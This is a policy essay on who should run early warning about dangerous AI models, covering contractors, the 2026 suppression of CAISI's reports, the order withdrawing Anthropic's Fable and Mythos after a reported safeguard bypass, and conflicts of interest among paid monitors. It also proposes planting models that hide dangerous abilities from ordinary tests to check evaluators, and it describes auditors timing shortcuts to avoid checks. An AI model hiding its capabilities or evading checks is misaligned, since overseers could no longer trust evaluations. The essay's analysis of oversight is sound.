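An official who mishandles a warning answers first to a manager, who can give orders, reassign the official or begin disciplinary action. Under an ordinary services contract, the government supervises the company and the company supervises its workers. A government manager who is unhappy with a contractor's analyst has to raise the problem through the contract. This arrangement needs capable contract supervisors, but an audit that the Senate intelligence committee's staff began in 2008 found that the intelligence agencies had too few experienced professionals to oversee billions of dollars of purchases. The committee also worried that contractors were helping to oversee the purchasing.

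Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can investigate both officials and contractors. An official who refuses to cooperate risks losing their job. Inspectors general can demand documents from a company, but most cannot compel people outside government to testify. A contract can close part of this gap by requiring the company to keep records and make its staff available for interviews.

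Congress has the most direct control over the number of officials because it sets the staffing caps. The caps do not cover contractors, so an agency could grow by hiring them without asking for more posts. To keep track of contractors, Congress passed a law in 2010 that requires each intelligence agency to estimate the number and cost of its core contractors every year, and a later law added descriptions of what contracted collectors and analysts do. Van Puyvelde's later book documents many more such measures, including several that failed to pass. But Congress gets these numbers from the agencies, and GAO's audit showed how unreliable they could be.

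Companies can also influence their overseers in ways an agency cannot. The Defense One opinion article *Secretive Private Intelligence Contractors Need Better Oversight* (2015) points out that firms involved in surveillance gave campaign money to members of Congress who oversaw it. Congress later protected telephone companies from private lawsuits over their help with the surveillance.

The courts do not always favour the contractor, however. The US government is immune from many claims for damages, but victims may still be able to sue a company it hired. Former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators there, and in November 2024 a US jury ordered it to pay them $42 million, 16 years after the case began. It can still be unclear who should investigate and prosecute contractors who misbehave overseas, as the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard,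 has noted.

Outsourcing adds commercial secrecy to official secrecy. Journalists and the public can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, although intelligence agencies may withhold classified ones. The Act generally does not cover records that only a company holds, and agencies can refuse to release a company's confidential business information. Agencies can also avoid advertising a contract on national security grounds, so the public may not know it exists. Van Puyvelde warns against exaggerating the contrast between agencies and contractors, since the intelligence agencies have never been open and the congressional committees that oversee them mostly meet in secret.

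### Were badly written contracts to blame?

Defenders of outsourcing can reply that many of these failures were the government's own. According to Small Wars Journal's *Profit Over Protection* (2025), the Interior Department issued a contract to CACI in 1998 for inventory management and computer support, but worded it so vaguely that the Army could later use it to send the company's staff to Abu Ghraib prison. The article is highly critical of contractors, yet it recommends better contracts rather than a ban, with precise descriptions of the work, payment for results instead of the number of staff, and a check on what the government can do itself before it hires anyone.

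A good contract has advantages over an ordinary civil service post. A government could require an early-warning contractor to test every major open-weight model within two weeks of release, report a dangerous result within a day and keep the raw data for inspectors. If the company missed these deadlines, the government could withhold payment or switch suppliers. It would be much harder to dismiss a government team that repeatedly missed its deadlines.

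GAO's findings support part of this reply. GAO reported errors in the agencies' records, not in the contractors' work. Two of the eight agencies could document their headcounts for almost every record, so good records were possible despite secrecy. The Departments of Homeland Security and State also had written procedures that generally met the 2011 policy letter's requirements for closely associated work.

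But the same findings make it risky to assume that governments will supervise well. An agency cannot enforce a contract properly if it does not know how many people are working on it or everything they are doing. The Justice Department took until April 2019 to issue the guidance that the 2011 letter called for. GAO closed its recommendations to the CIA, ODNI, the Energy Department and the Treasury although none of them had fully followed the letter. Most of these agencies were slow to write better contracts, though they could have done so throughout this period.

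Ending a contract is also difficult. Van Puyvelde describes a market dominated by a few large companies, with the government as the main customer. New firms struggle to compete because their staff need security clearances, and agencies often invite only one company to bid to protect secrets. Where the work is unpredictable, the agency may agree to cover the company's costs, which gives the company less reason to stay within budget. If the agency has also lost its own experts, cancelling the contract could leave it with nobody to do the work.

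Another problem is that the most important result of early warning is hard to measure. *Profit Over Protection* notes that some intelligence contracts judge success by the number of reports, which encourages contractors to produce repetitive ones. Paying for accuracy could also fail, because real dangers may be rare. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, a company that never raises an alarm will be right about 99% of models. A contract can enforce speed, coverage and record-keeping much more easily than good judgment about which models are dangerous.

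### Which steps could a contractor run?

Under the US rules, an agency could contract out most of the first two steps of a warning and some of the work in the other two. The table applies the general definition to early warning.

| Step | What a contractor could do | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Test models, search public sources, monitor commercial data | Use legal powers to demand access to a developer's models or records |
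| Analyse it | Judge what a model can do and write an assessment | Keep enough expertise to check the assessment, and decide whether to adopt it |
| Warn | Brief officials and draft alerts | Decide whether to issue a warning in the government's name |
| Respond | Repair software and give technical advice | Restrict a model, impose export controls or order agencies to act |

The third step is the least clear, because telling an official about a danger counts as advice, while a public alert can commit the government to a position and move markets. Dana Priest and William Arkin, two journalists whom Van Puyvelde quotes, reported that contractors could fly armed drones but had to give the controls to a CIA officer or a member of the armed forces once the aircraft was within firing range. An early-warning contractor could similarly do the work leading up to an official alert and leave the alert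 itself to a government employee.

The government employee who approves a contractor's alerts would need to know enough to disagree with the contractor. If the agency kept only a few generalists for this job, the contractor could in practice make the government's decisions, even though the agency complied with the ban on outsourcing them. A small body such as the Commerce Department's testing centre would therefore have to spend part of its budget on its own testers, even if it bought most of its testing from outside.

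These limits apply only to work that the government buys. A commercial intelligence provider or a non-profit such as METR can collect and analyse evidence itself, then warn the public without an official's approval. It must still respect any secrecy agreement it has signed, and it cannot force anyone to respond.

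## Can a government silence a warning it does not want?

A public agency speaks for the government, so the government can usually stop it from speaking. In 2026 the Trump administration removed the head of CAISI, the US testing institute, and restricted what it could publish. No public evidence shows that anyone changed a test result. Private firms are freer to publish, but a government can also silence a firm that needs its licences, contracts or goodwill.

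### CAISSI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as CAISI's new director. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him in April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. The Washington Post, cited by MeriTalk, reports that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

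The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply chain risk" in February because the company would not drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Burns seems to have lost the post because he had worked for Anthropic in particular, since Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, stayed on. Burns had no time to produce any findings that could have led to his removal.

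In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISSI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June, officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect. One of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISSI could still test models and share the results inside government.

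The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people hack computers or make biological weapons. This is a serious reason, because an attacker can learn from a detailed evaluation which model to use and which of its safeguards fail. But CAISSI could have left out those details and still told the public how dangerous a model was. Rivalry between departments may also have contributed, since some officials thought the executive order was giving a new group the work that CAISSI already did.

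CAISSI kept publishing on Chinese models during the pause. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), issued under the institute's old name, is dated 8 July. It rated the Chinese model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model, followed later that month. NIST's website also carries an item on a third, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. The public could still learn from CAISSI about dangerous capabilities in Chinese models, but its findings on the strongest American ones stayed inside government.

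Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because its reports had helped American companies avoid insecure Chinese models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the changes of director and the blocked reports. Khanna also cited reporting that CAISSI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both in its AI plan. Those findings would have embarrassed China rather than any American developer, so a wish to protect US industry cannot explain everything CAISSI has left unpublished.

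Fall had resigned by then, after three months. Khanna's letter attributes the resignation to the White House, but a Commerce official said the appointment was always temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November there was still no permanent director, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute was doing both jobs.

In October, the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that a White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, when the Associated Press revealed the request for staff to report informally to the White House, critics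 feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

Others thought the move could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISSI's tests had little influence on the government's biggest AI decision of the year. Kratsios has also told Congress that the institute would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). Closeness to political leaders does not have to silence an institute, since UK AISI publishes widely despite its links to the prime minister. But one of CAISSI's proposed new supervisors had helped to order the pause.

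### Executive Order 14409

The order that prompted the pause, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives the NSA the leading role in judging how well a model can hack. Under the order, the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA must design classified tests and set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The Commerce Department is only consulted.

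The scheme is voluntary, and nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that the government could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

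The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The NSA also has a use for models that are good at hacking, and might prefer to keep some of their abilities secret.

A government can miss a warning without anyone trying to suppress it. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not trigger the process. The White House has also lost many of the people who would have understood such a warning. It had as many as 30 staff working on biological security at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. After Trump returned, at times nobody worked on it full time, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.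 The White House says it is committed to dealing with the risk and is strengthening the earlier policy.

On 3 August the White House said its AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials did disclose that the framework leaves out open models (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). That exclusion makes CAISI's published work on Chinese open models more important.

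The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed very little. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

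Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the US has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of an encryption product, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI. At present, outsiders cannot tell whether it is acting on the warnings it receives.

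### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

In June the government acted quickly on a warning it took seriously. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by Anthropic's account, they gave it a 90-minute deadline. In the early evening the company received a letter that barred all foreign nationals,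 including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* says Lutnick signed it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

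Anthropic reported on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that in one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and said all of them could do it. If so, Amazon had found a gap in Fable's safeguards but no new dangerous capability. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

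Less is known about the administration's side, because it has published neither the letter nor its reasons. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Another source said that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, so a fix was possible, although the filter also blocks more requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

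Anthropic also wrote that CAISSI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was useful evidence about whether the alarm had been false. But CAISSI's own reports were on hold, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of tests on its own model.

The directive's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

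Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release it more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the "voluntary" framework has become compulsory in practice, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

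A developer that needs official approval for its next model has good reason to tell the government about a danger, but also to avoid contradicting the government in public. Anthropic publicly contradicted the government on the day of the order, but by the end of June it had promised to show the government its reports on the misuse of its models before publishing them. That gives officials a chance to object, though Anthropic did not promise them a veto.

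### The Iraq weapons estimates

The public record on CAISSI covers who ran it and what it could publish. Official inquiries into the Iraq War examined the harder question of whether politicians can change what analysts conclude.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told Congress in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They had written the estimate in about three weeks, while the Bush administration was making its case for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme.

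The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. It found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing them. Three Democratic members added that the report did not fully explain how much pressure the agencies had been under. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in 2005. All the analysts it interviewed denied that political pressure had changed their judgments, but the commission thought they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. It had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

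In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review also found no deliberate distortion, but it criticised the government's public dossier on Iraq for leaving out warnings about the limits of the intelligence. The Senate committee found the same fault in the public version of the American estimate. In both countries, the public read a more confident assessment than the classified one.

These inquiries are good evidence that nobody directly ordered analysts to change their conclusions, but weaker evidence that politics had no effect. Analysts may not notice that they have become less sceptical of a conclusion their leaders want, and an investigator cannot easily find doubts the analysts never wrote down. The 2002 error was also a false alarm, and a government that wanted a reason to restrict a foreign AI model could encourage its analysts to exaggerate in the same way.

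### Are private firms harder to silence?

Commercial satellite companies are a useful test case because they collect evidence of military threats and sell it to many customers, much as a private intelligence provider might do with evidence about AI.

In March 2025 the American company Maxar cut off Ukrainian users of a US government imagery service, after the Trump administration suspended intelligence support for Ukraine. The users regained access within days. The government had paid for the service and could decide who used it. Maxar's contracts with its other customers continued, so the case shows the power of a large customer more than a general power to censor.

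Planet Labs, another American company, went further in 2026. During the war with Iran it first delayed releasing its images of the region, then told customers in April that it would withhold them indefinitely, at the US government's request. The restriction affected journalists and researchers as well as governments. Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images to attack American and allied forces, which is a real danger in wartime. But the same images could have let outsiders check official statements about the damage.

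An American satellite company cannot easily refuse a government request to withhold images. It needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate imaging satellites, and the government can restrict its work on national security grounds. The government is also one of the industry's biggest customers. In 2001 it bought temporary exclusive rights to the best commercial images of Afghanistan. But foreign companies do not need an American licence, so a customer who cannot get an image from Planet may be able to buy one from a European or Chinese competitor.

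An AI monitor would often have more freedom than a satellite company. Nobody in the United States needs a licence to test an open-weight model and publish the results, and American courts have rarely allowed the government to block publication in advance. The Loss of Control Observatory is based in Britain and does not need an American contract.

A private firm loses some of its freedom to issue warnings if it wants better evidence. A firm that handles classified material must follow the government's secrecy rules. METR's access depends on developers, which may be wary of angering the government. The clearances that the NSA was considering for cryptography research would put some of the developers' scientists under similar rules. A draft US bill would have CAISSI license the firms that audit AI models. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but the government could also threaten to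 withdraw a firm's licence.

### Which protections work?

Fixed terms are meant to stop a government from dismissing an official who brings bad news, but they have a poor recent record in the United States. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was in the second year of a four-year term when Trump dismissed her in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. In Britain, Lord Butler's review suggested that the head of the Joint Intelligence Committee be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", who would probably be in their last job and so would not need a minister's favour to get another. Such an official might be less swayed by ambition, but a government could still dismiss them.

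**Publication by default** worked better in the same case. The bureau releases its figures on dates it announces in advance. Five weeks after the dismissal, it published even less welcome news, a preliminary estimate that it had overstated employment by 911,000 jobs. An AI testing body could similarly promise a short public summary of every evaluation by a set date, and require officials to give a written reason for withholding one. Dangerous details could stay secret. Any delay would at least be visible, whereas outsiders can't be sure whether an institute with no timetable is withholding a finding.

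**Statutory duties to report** can get a warning to Congress when the public cannot see it. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed, and Congress received it within weeks. The duty worked because a second official knew about the complaint and was willing to speak. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

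De Mooy would add a requirement to tell Congress or an inspector general whenever the AI reviewers fail to report, and to publish each year how many models they examined and with what results. If the reviewers kept failing to report, the programme would lapse until Congress renewed it. Transformer also argues that writing CAISSI into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A law could not guarantee that anyone would act on CAISSI's findings, or that its director would keep the job.

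**A second body with the same access** makes a warning harder to suppress, since a government would have to silence both. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau saw the same evidence as the other agencies and disagreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Its dissent did not change the main judgment of the classified estimate, but it appeared in the text, so members of Congress could read it before they voted on the war.

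UK AISI already fills this role for some AI models. It answers to a different government, and it worked with CAISSI on the Kimi K3 assessment published during the pause. But Washington can cut off UK AISI's access to American models. The June order against Fable and Mythos applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards only weeks before the order.

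## Do paid monitors report honestly?

Even a monitor that is free to report may have financial reasons to mislead. In several industries, paid monitors have reported falsely on a large scale when honest reports would have cost them money. But researchers in India cut pollution auditors' false reports by about 80%, mainly by changing who chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work. These reforms would be harder to apply to AI, where dangers may be rarer and are more difficult to measure.

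### Three conflicts of interest

A monitor paid by the developer it evaluates has a reason to understate danger, because the developer can replace it if its findings delay a release. The monitor may therefore soften a finding, leave it out, or report it only to the developer.

**Selling the remedy** gives a monitor a reason to exaggerate. A security company that reports a wave of AI-assisted hacking may also sell protection against it. It may also look hardest for the dangers its products can fix, so its customers could get the wrong idea of which danger is worst even if every warning is accurate.

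**A monitor that judges its own work** has a reason to report success. A firm that designed a model's safeguards may overrate them and miss a danger, while a forecaster who has publicly predicted a dangerous model may be too quick to find one. Officials can have this conflict as easily as contractors, because they also have reputations to protect.

### The CIA's contract psychologists

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA hired two psychologists to help it interrogate suspected terrorists. According to the 2014 report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they had worked at a US Air Force school that prepares personnel for capture, but neither had been an interrogator. They drew up the CIA's list of coercive techniques and used them on some of its most important prisoners. They also judged whether prisoners were mentally fit for the techniques to continue, and helped assess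 whether the programme worked.

CIA medical staff complained to the inspector general that the same psychologists used an interrogation technique that only they were approved to use, judged how well it worked, and implicitly proposed more of it. The psychologists reportedly earned $1,800 a day, four times as much as interrogators who could not use the technique.

The conflict came up again in January 2003 over the prisoner Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whose previous interrogators thought he had been mainly truthful. One of the psychologists proposed using the full range of coercive techniques on him, and was to carry out both the psychological assessment and the interrogation. The CIA's chief of interrogations drafted a cable in protest, arguing that a psychologist should be "a detached observer" who could stop an interrogator from going too far. The cable apparently never reached the detention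 site, and headquarters approved a plan to resume the techniques. In October 2004 the same psychologist and another interrogator concluded that al-Nashiri had provided "essentially no actionable information".

In 2013 the CIA replied that its staff psychologists had taken over almost all assessments of prisoners by April 2003, and that the contractors had later helped to assess only prisoners they had not interrogated. The committee called this inaccurate. In June 2003 the two contractors had assessed Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom they had interrogated, and recommended monthly evaluations by an interrogator he knew. The company they formed in 2005 received $81 million before the CIA ended its contract in 2009.

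The committee worked from documents and did not interview those involved. Its Republican minority and the CIA disputed parts of the report, and Lawfare compared the three accounts. The documents are strong evidence that the conflict of interest existed and that CIA staff recognised it, but weaker evidence that money changed the psychologists' judgment, since they may have sincerely believed in their methods. CIA employees, who earned no such fees, also pressed for harsher treatment than the interrogators on site thought necessary, and the agency gave the Justice Department inaccurate examples of the programme's success. Replacing the contractors with officials would have removed the financial conflict, but the CIA would still have been judging its own programme.

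### USIS and the unreviewed background checks

USIS had a different problem, because its money came from the government and not from the people it investigated. It did background checks for federal jobs and security clearances. The company was part of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, until OPM privatised it in 1996. By 2014 it did almost half of the investigations the government contracted out.

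OPM paid USIS between $95 and $2,500 for each case. USIS received 90% of the fee when it submitted the case, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014). Before submitting a case, USIS had to review the quality of every investigator's report. One of its executives, Blake Percival, said the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to submit unfinished cases. He sued on the government's behalf under a whistleblower law, and the Justice Department later joined the lawsuit.

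The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleges that USIS skipped the review of one or more reports in at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of its cases in that period. Employees allegedly used software to mark reports in bulk as reviewed, and managers told them how many to release to meet revenue targets. OPM paid the company $11.7 million in bonuses for 2008 to 2010, based partly on how quickly it finished its work.

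Under a separate contract, USIS also did the final check on some completed cases for OPM, including cases its own investigators had handled. The Justice Department alleged that USIS staff worked out which types of case federal reviewers were likely to examine and took care not to skip the review on those. It alleged that they also held back from skipping reviews while government auditors were on site.

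OPM nearly caught USIS in April 2011, when it noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in about a week and that no reviewer had opened many of the reports marked as reviewed. The company blamed software problems. By the government's account, the practice continued for another 17 months.

In 2015 USIS and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The Justice Department said that the claims against them were only allegations and that nobody had determined liability.

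Government-run vetting had been poor as well. In 1999 Congress's auditors examined 530 investigations by the Defense Department and found that the vast majority did not meet federal standards. Half had taken 204 days or more. USIS was much faster, but if the government's allegations are true, it probably gained some of that speed by skipping the reviews.

A contract for early warning could go wrong in the same way. If an agency pays a contractor to test every major open-weight model within two weeks, the contractor can meet the deadline by testing carelessly and recording the work as complete. The agency would need to repeat some of the tests itself, and it should keep the contractor out of that process so that the contractor cannot learn which tests will be repeated.

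### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The CIA and USIS cases cannot show how much the payment arrangements mattered, because nobody knows what the same people would have reported under different ones. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial that could show this, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and sent the results to the regulator. An audit often cost less than the measurements would have, which suggested that some auditors were making up the numbers.

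The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
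- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this to about 5%. The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one.

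Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This result is less certain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports had the most effect on plants that expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, but it usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities when readings were more than ten times the limit.

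Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Auditors reported much higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would do little, for example, because an auditor could keep the extra money and still fake the readings. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors might eventually collude with the engineers who check them.

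### Who pays for credit ratings?

A credit rating is closer to an early warning than a pollution reading is, because it concerns a future danger. A rating agency estimates how likely a company that sells bonds, called an issuer, is to repay investors. Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

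This is good evidence that the source of the money affected the ratings, though it is weaker than a randomised trial because other things may have changed in 1974. The higher ratings were also not necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues, by contrast, that contracts between agencies and issuers should improve the flow of non-public information. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, since a developer may show more to a firm it has hired than to one it has no contract with.

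People who read a monitor's reports can sometimes correct for its bias. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest on a bond when its issuer-paid rating was more favourable than its investor-paid rating. Investors could make this correction only because they had a second rating to compare, and the public often has no second assessment of an unreleased AI model.

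### Would the same reforms work for AI?

A developer that hires its own evaluator has much the same arrangement as a Gujarat plant under the old system. A government could instead collect a levy from developers, use it to pay evaluators, and decide who tests which model. A second team could repeat some of the tests. Nobody seems to have rechecked a random sample of AI evaluators' work, so the size of any bias is unknown.

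Rechecks would catch fewer dishonest evaluators if dangerous models are rare. About 44% of the readings that engineers took at plants under the old system were over the limit. If an auditor had passed everything, rechecking 20% of the readings would have exposed a false result about once for every 11 readings the auditor reported. If only 1 AI model in 100 is dangerous and an evaluator passes them all, rechecking 20% of the models would expose a false result about once for every 500 models evaluated, even if the second team never made a mistake.

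The penalty would have to be correspondingly larger. Suppose an evaluator gains *g* each time it passes a model without testing it properly, has a probability *q* of being caught by a recheck each time, and loses *L* if caught. It gains on average from cheating whenever *g* is greater than *qL*. To deter it, *L* must be more than 11 times *g* at the Gujarat rate and more than 500 times *g* in the AI example. Few evaluators could afford such a fine, so deterrence would have to come mainly from the threat of losing their licence or reputation.

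An agency could raise the chance of exposing bad evaluations by planting dangerous models. It could secretly train a model to exploit software flaws but hide this ability in ordinary tests, then see which evaluators noticed. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever pays a monitor changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. If 1 assignment in 10 were a plant, an evaluator who approved every model would soon be caught. The planted models would have to resemble real ones closely, though, or evaluators would recognize them and work hard only on those.

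Accuracy bonuses would also be harder to design for AI evaluators than for the engineers in Gujarat, who measured the same chemicals at the same places with the same methods. Two AI evaluators can honestly reach different results because one tried harder to bring out a model's abilities. If the government paid evaluators for agreeing with the second team, they might learn to guess its answer, and an evaluator who was the only one to find a real danger would lose money.

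Random assignment works best with many monitors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms took part, but few organisations can test a frontier model well. Each new evaluator must also learn how a developer's systems work, which exposes the developer's secrets to another firm. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where monitors need time to learn a client's business. For example, a government could assign an evaluator for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it.

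### Evaluators' fees, shares and other business

METR took no fee from developers for its two investigations in 2026, but it needed their consent for access, so paying it from a central fund would not have fully removed its conflict of interest. Developers pay Irregular, and they may also pay the outside auditors that several companies have promised the White House they will hire.

Undisclosed funding can damage trust even if the results are honest. In 2024 OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create hundreds of problems for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December, when OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. The following April, Epoch tested the released version of o3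 and reported a score of about 10%. The versions and test conditions differed, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated, but Epoch had at least published an unflattering result about a company that funded it.

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could lose money if a warning delays a release, and so may be tempted not to give one. Owning shares in a rival would create the opposite temptation. Former employees are among the best-qualified evaluators, but they may still hold shares from their old jobs, and shares in a private company are difficult to sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, evaluators will have less excuse for keeping their shares.

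Officials face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than private evaluators. A US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, unless the holdings are small or they receive a waiver. In 2025 the White House gave a waiver to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had investments in the industry. The law does not cover staff at contractors or non-profits, so a government would have to write similar rules into its contracts.

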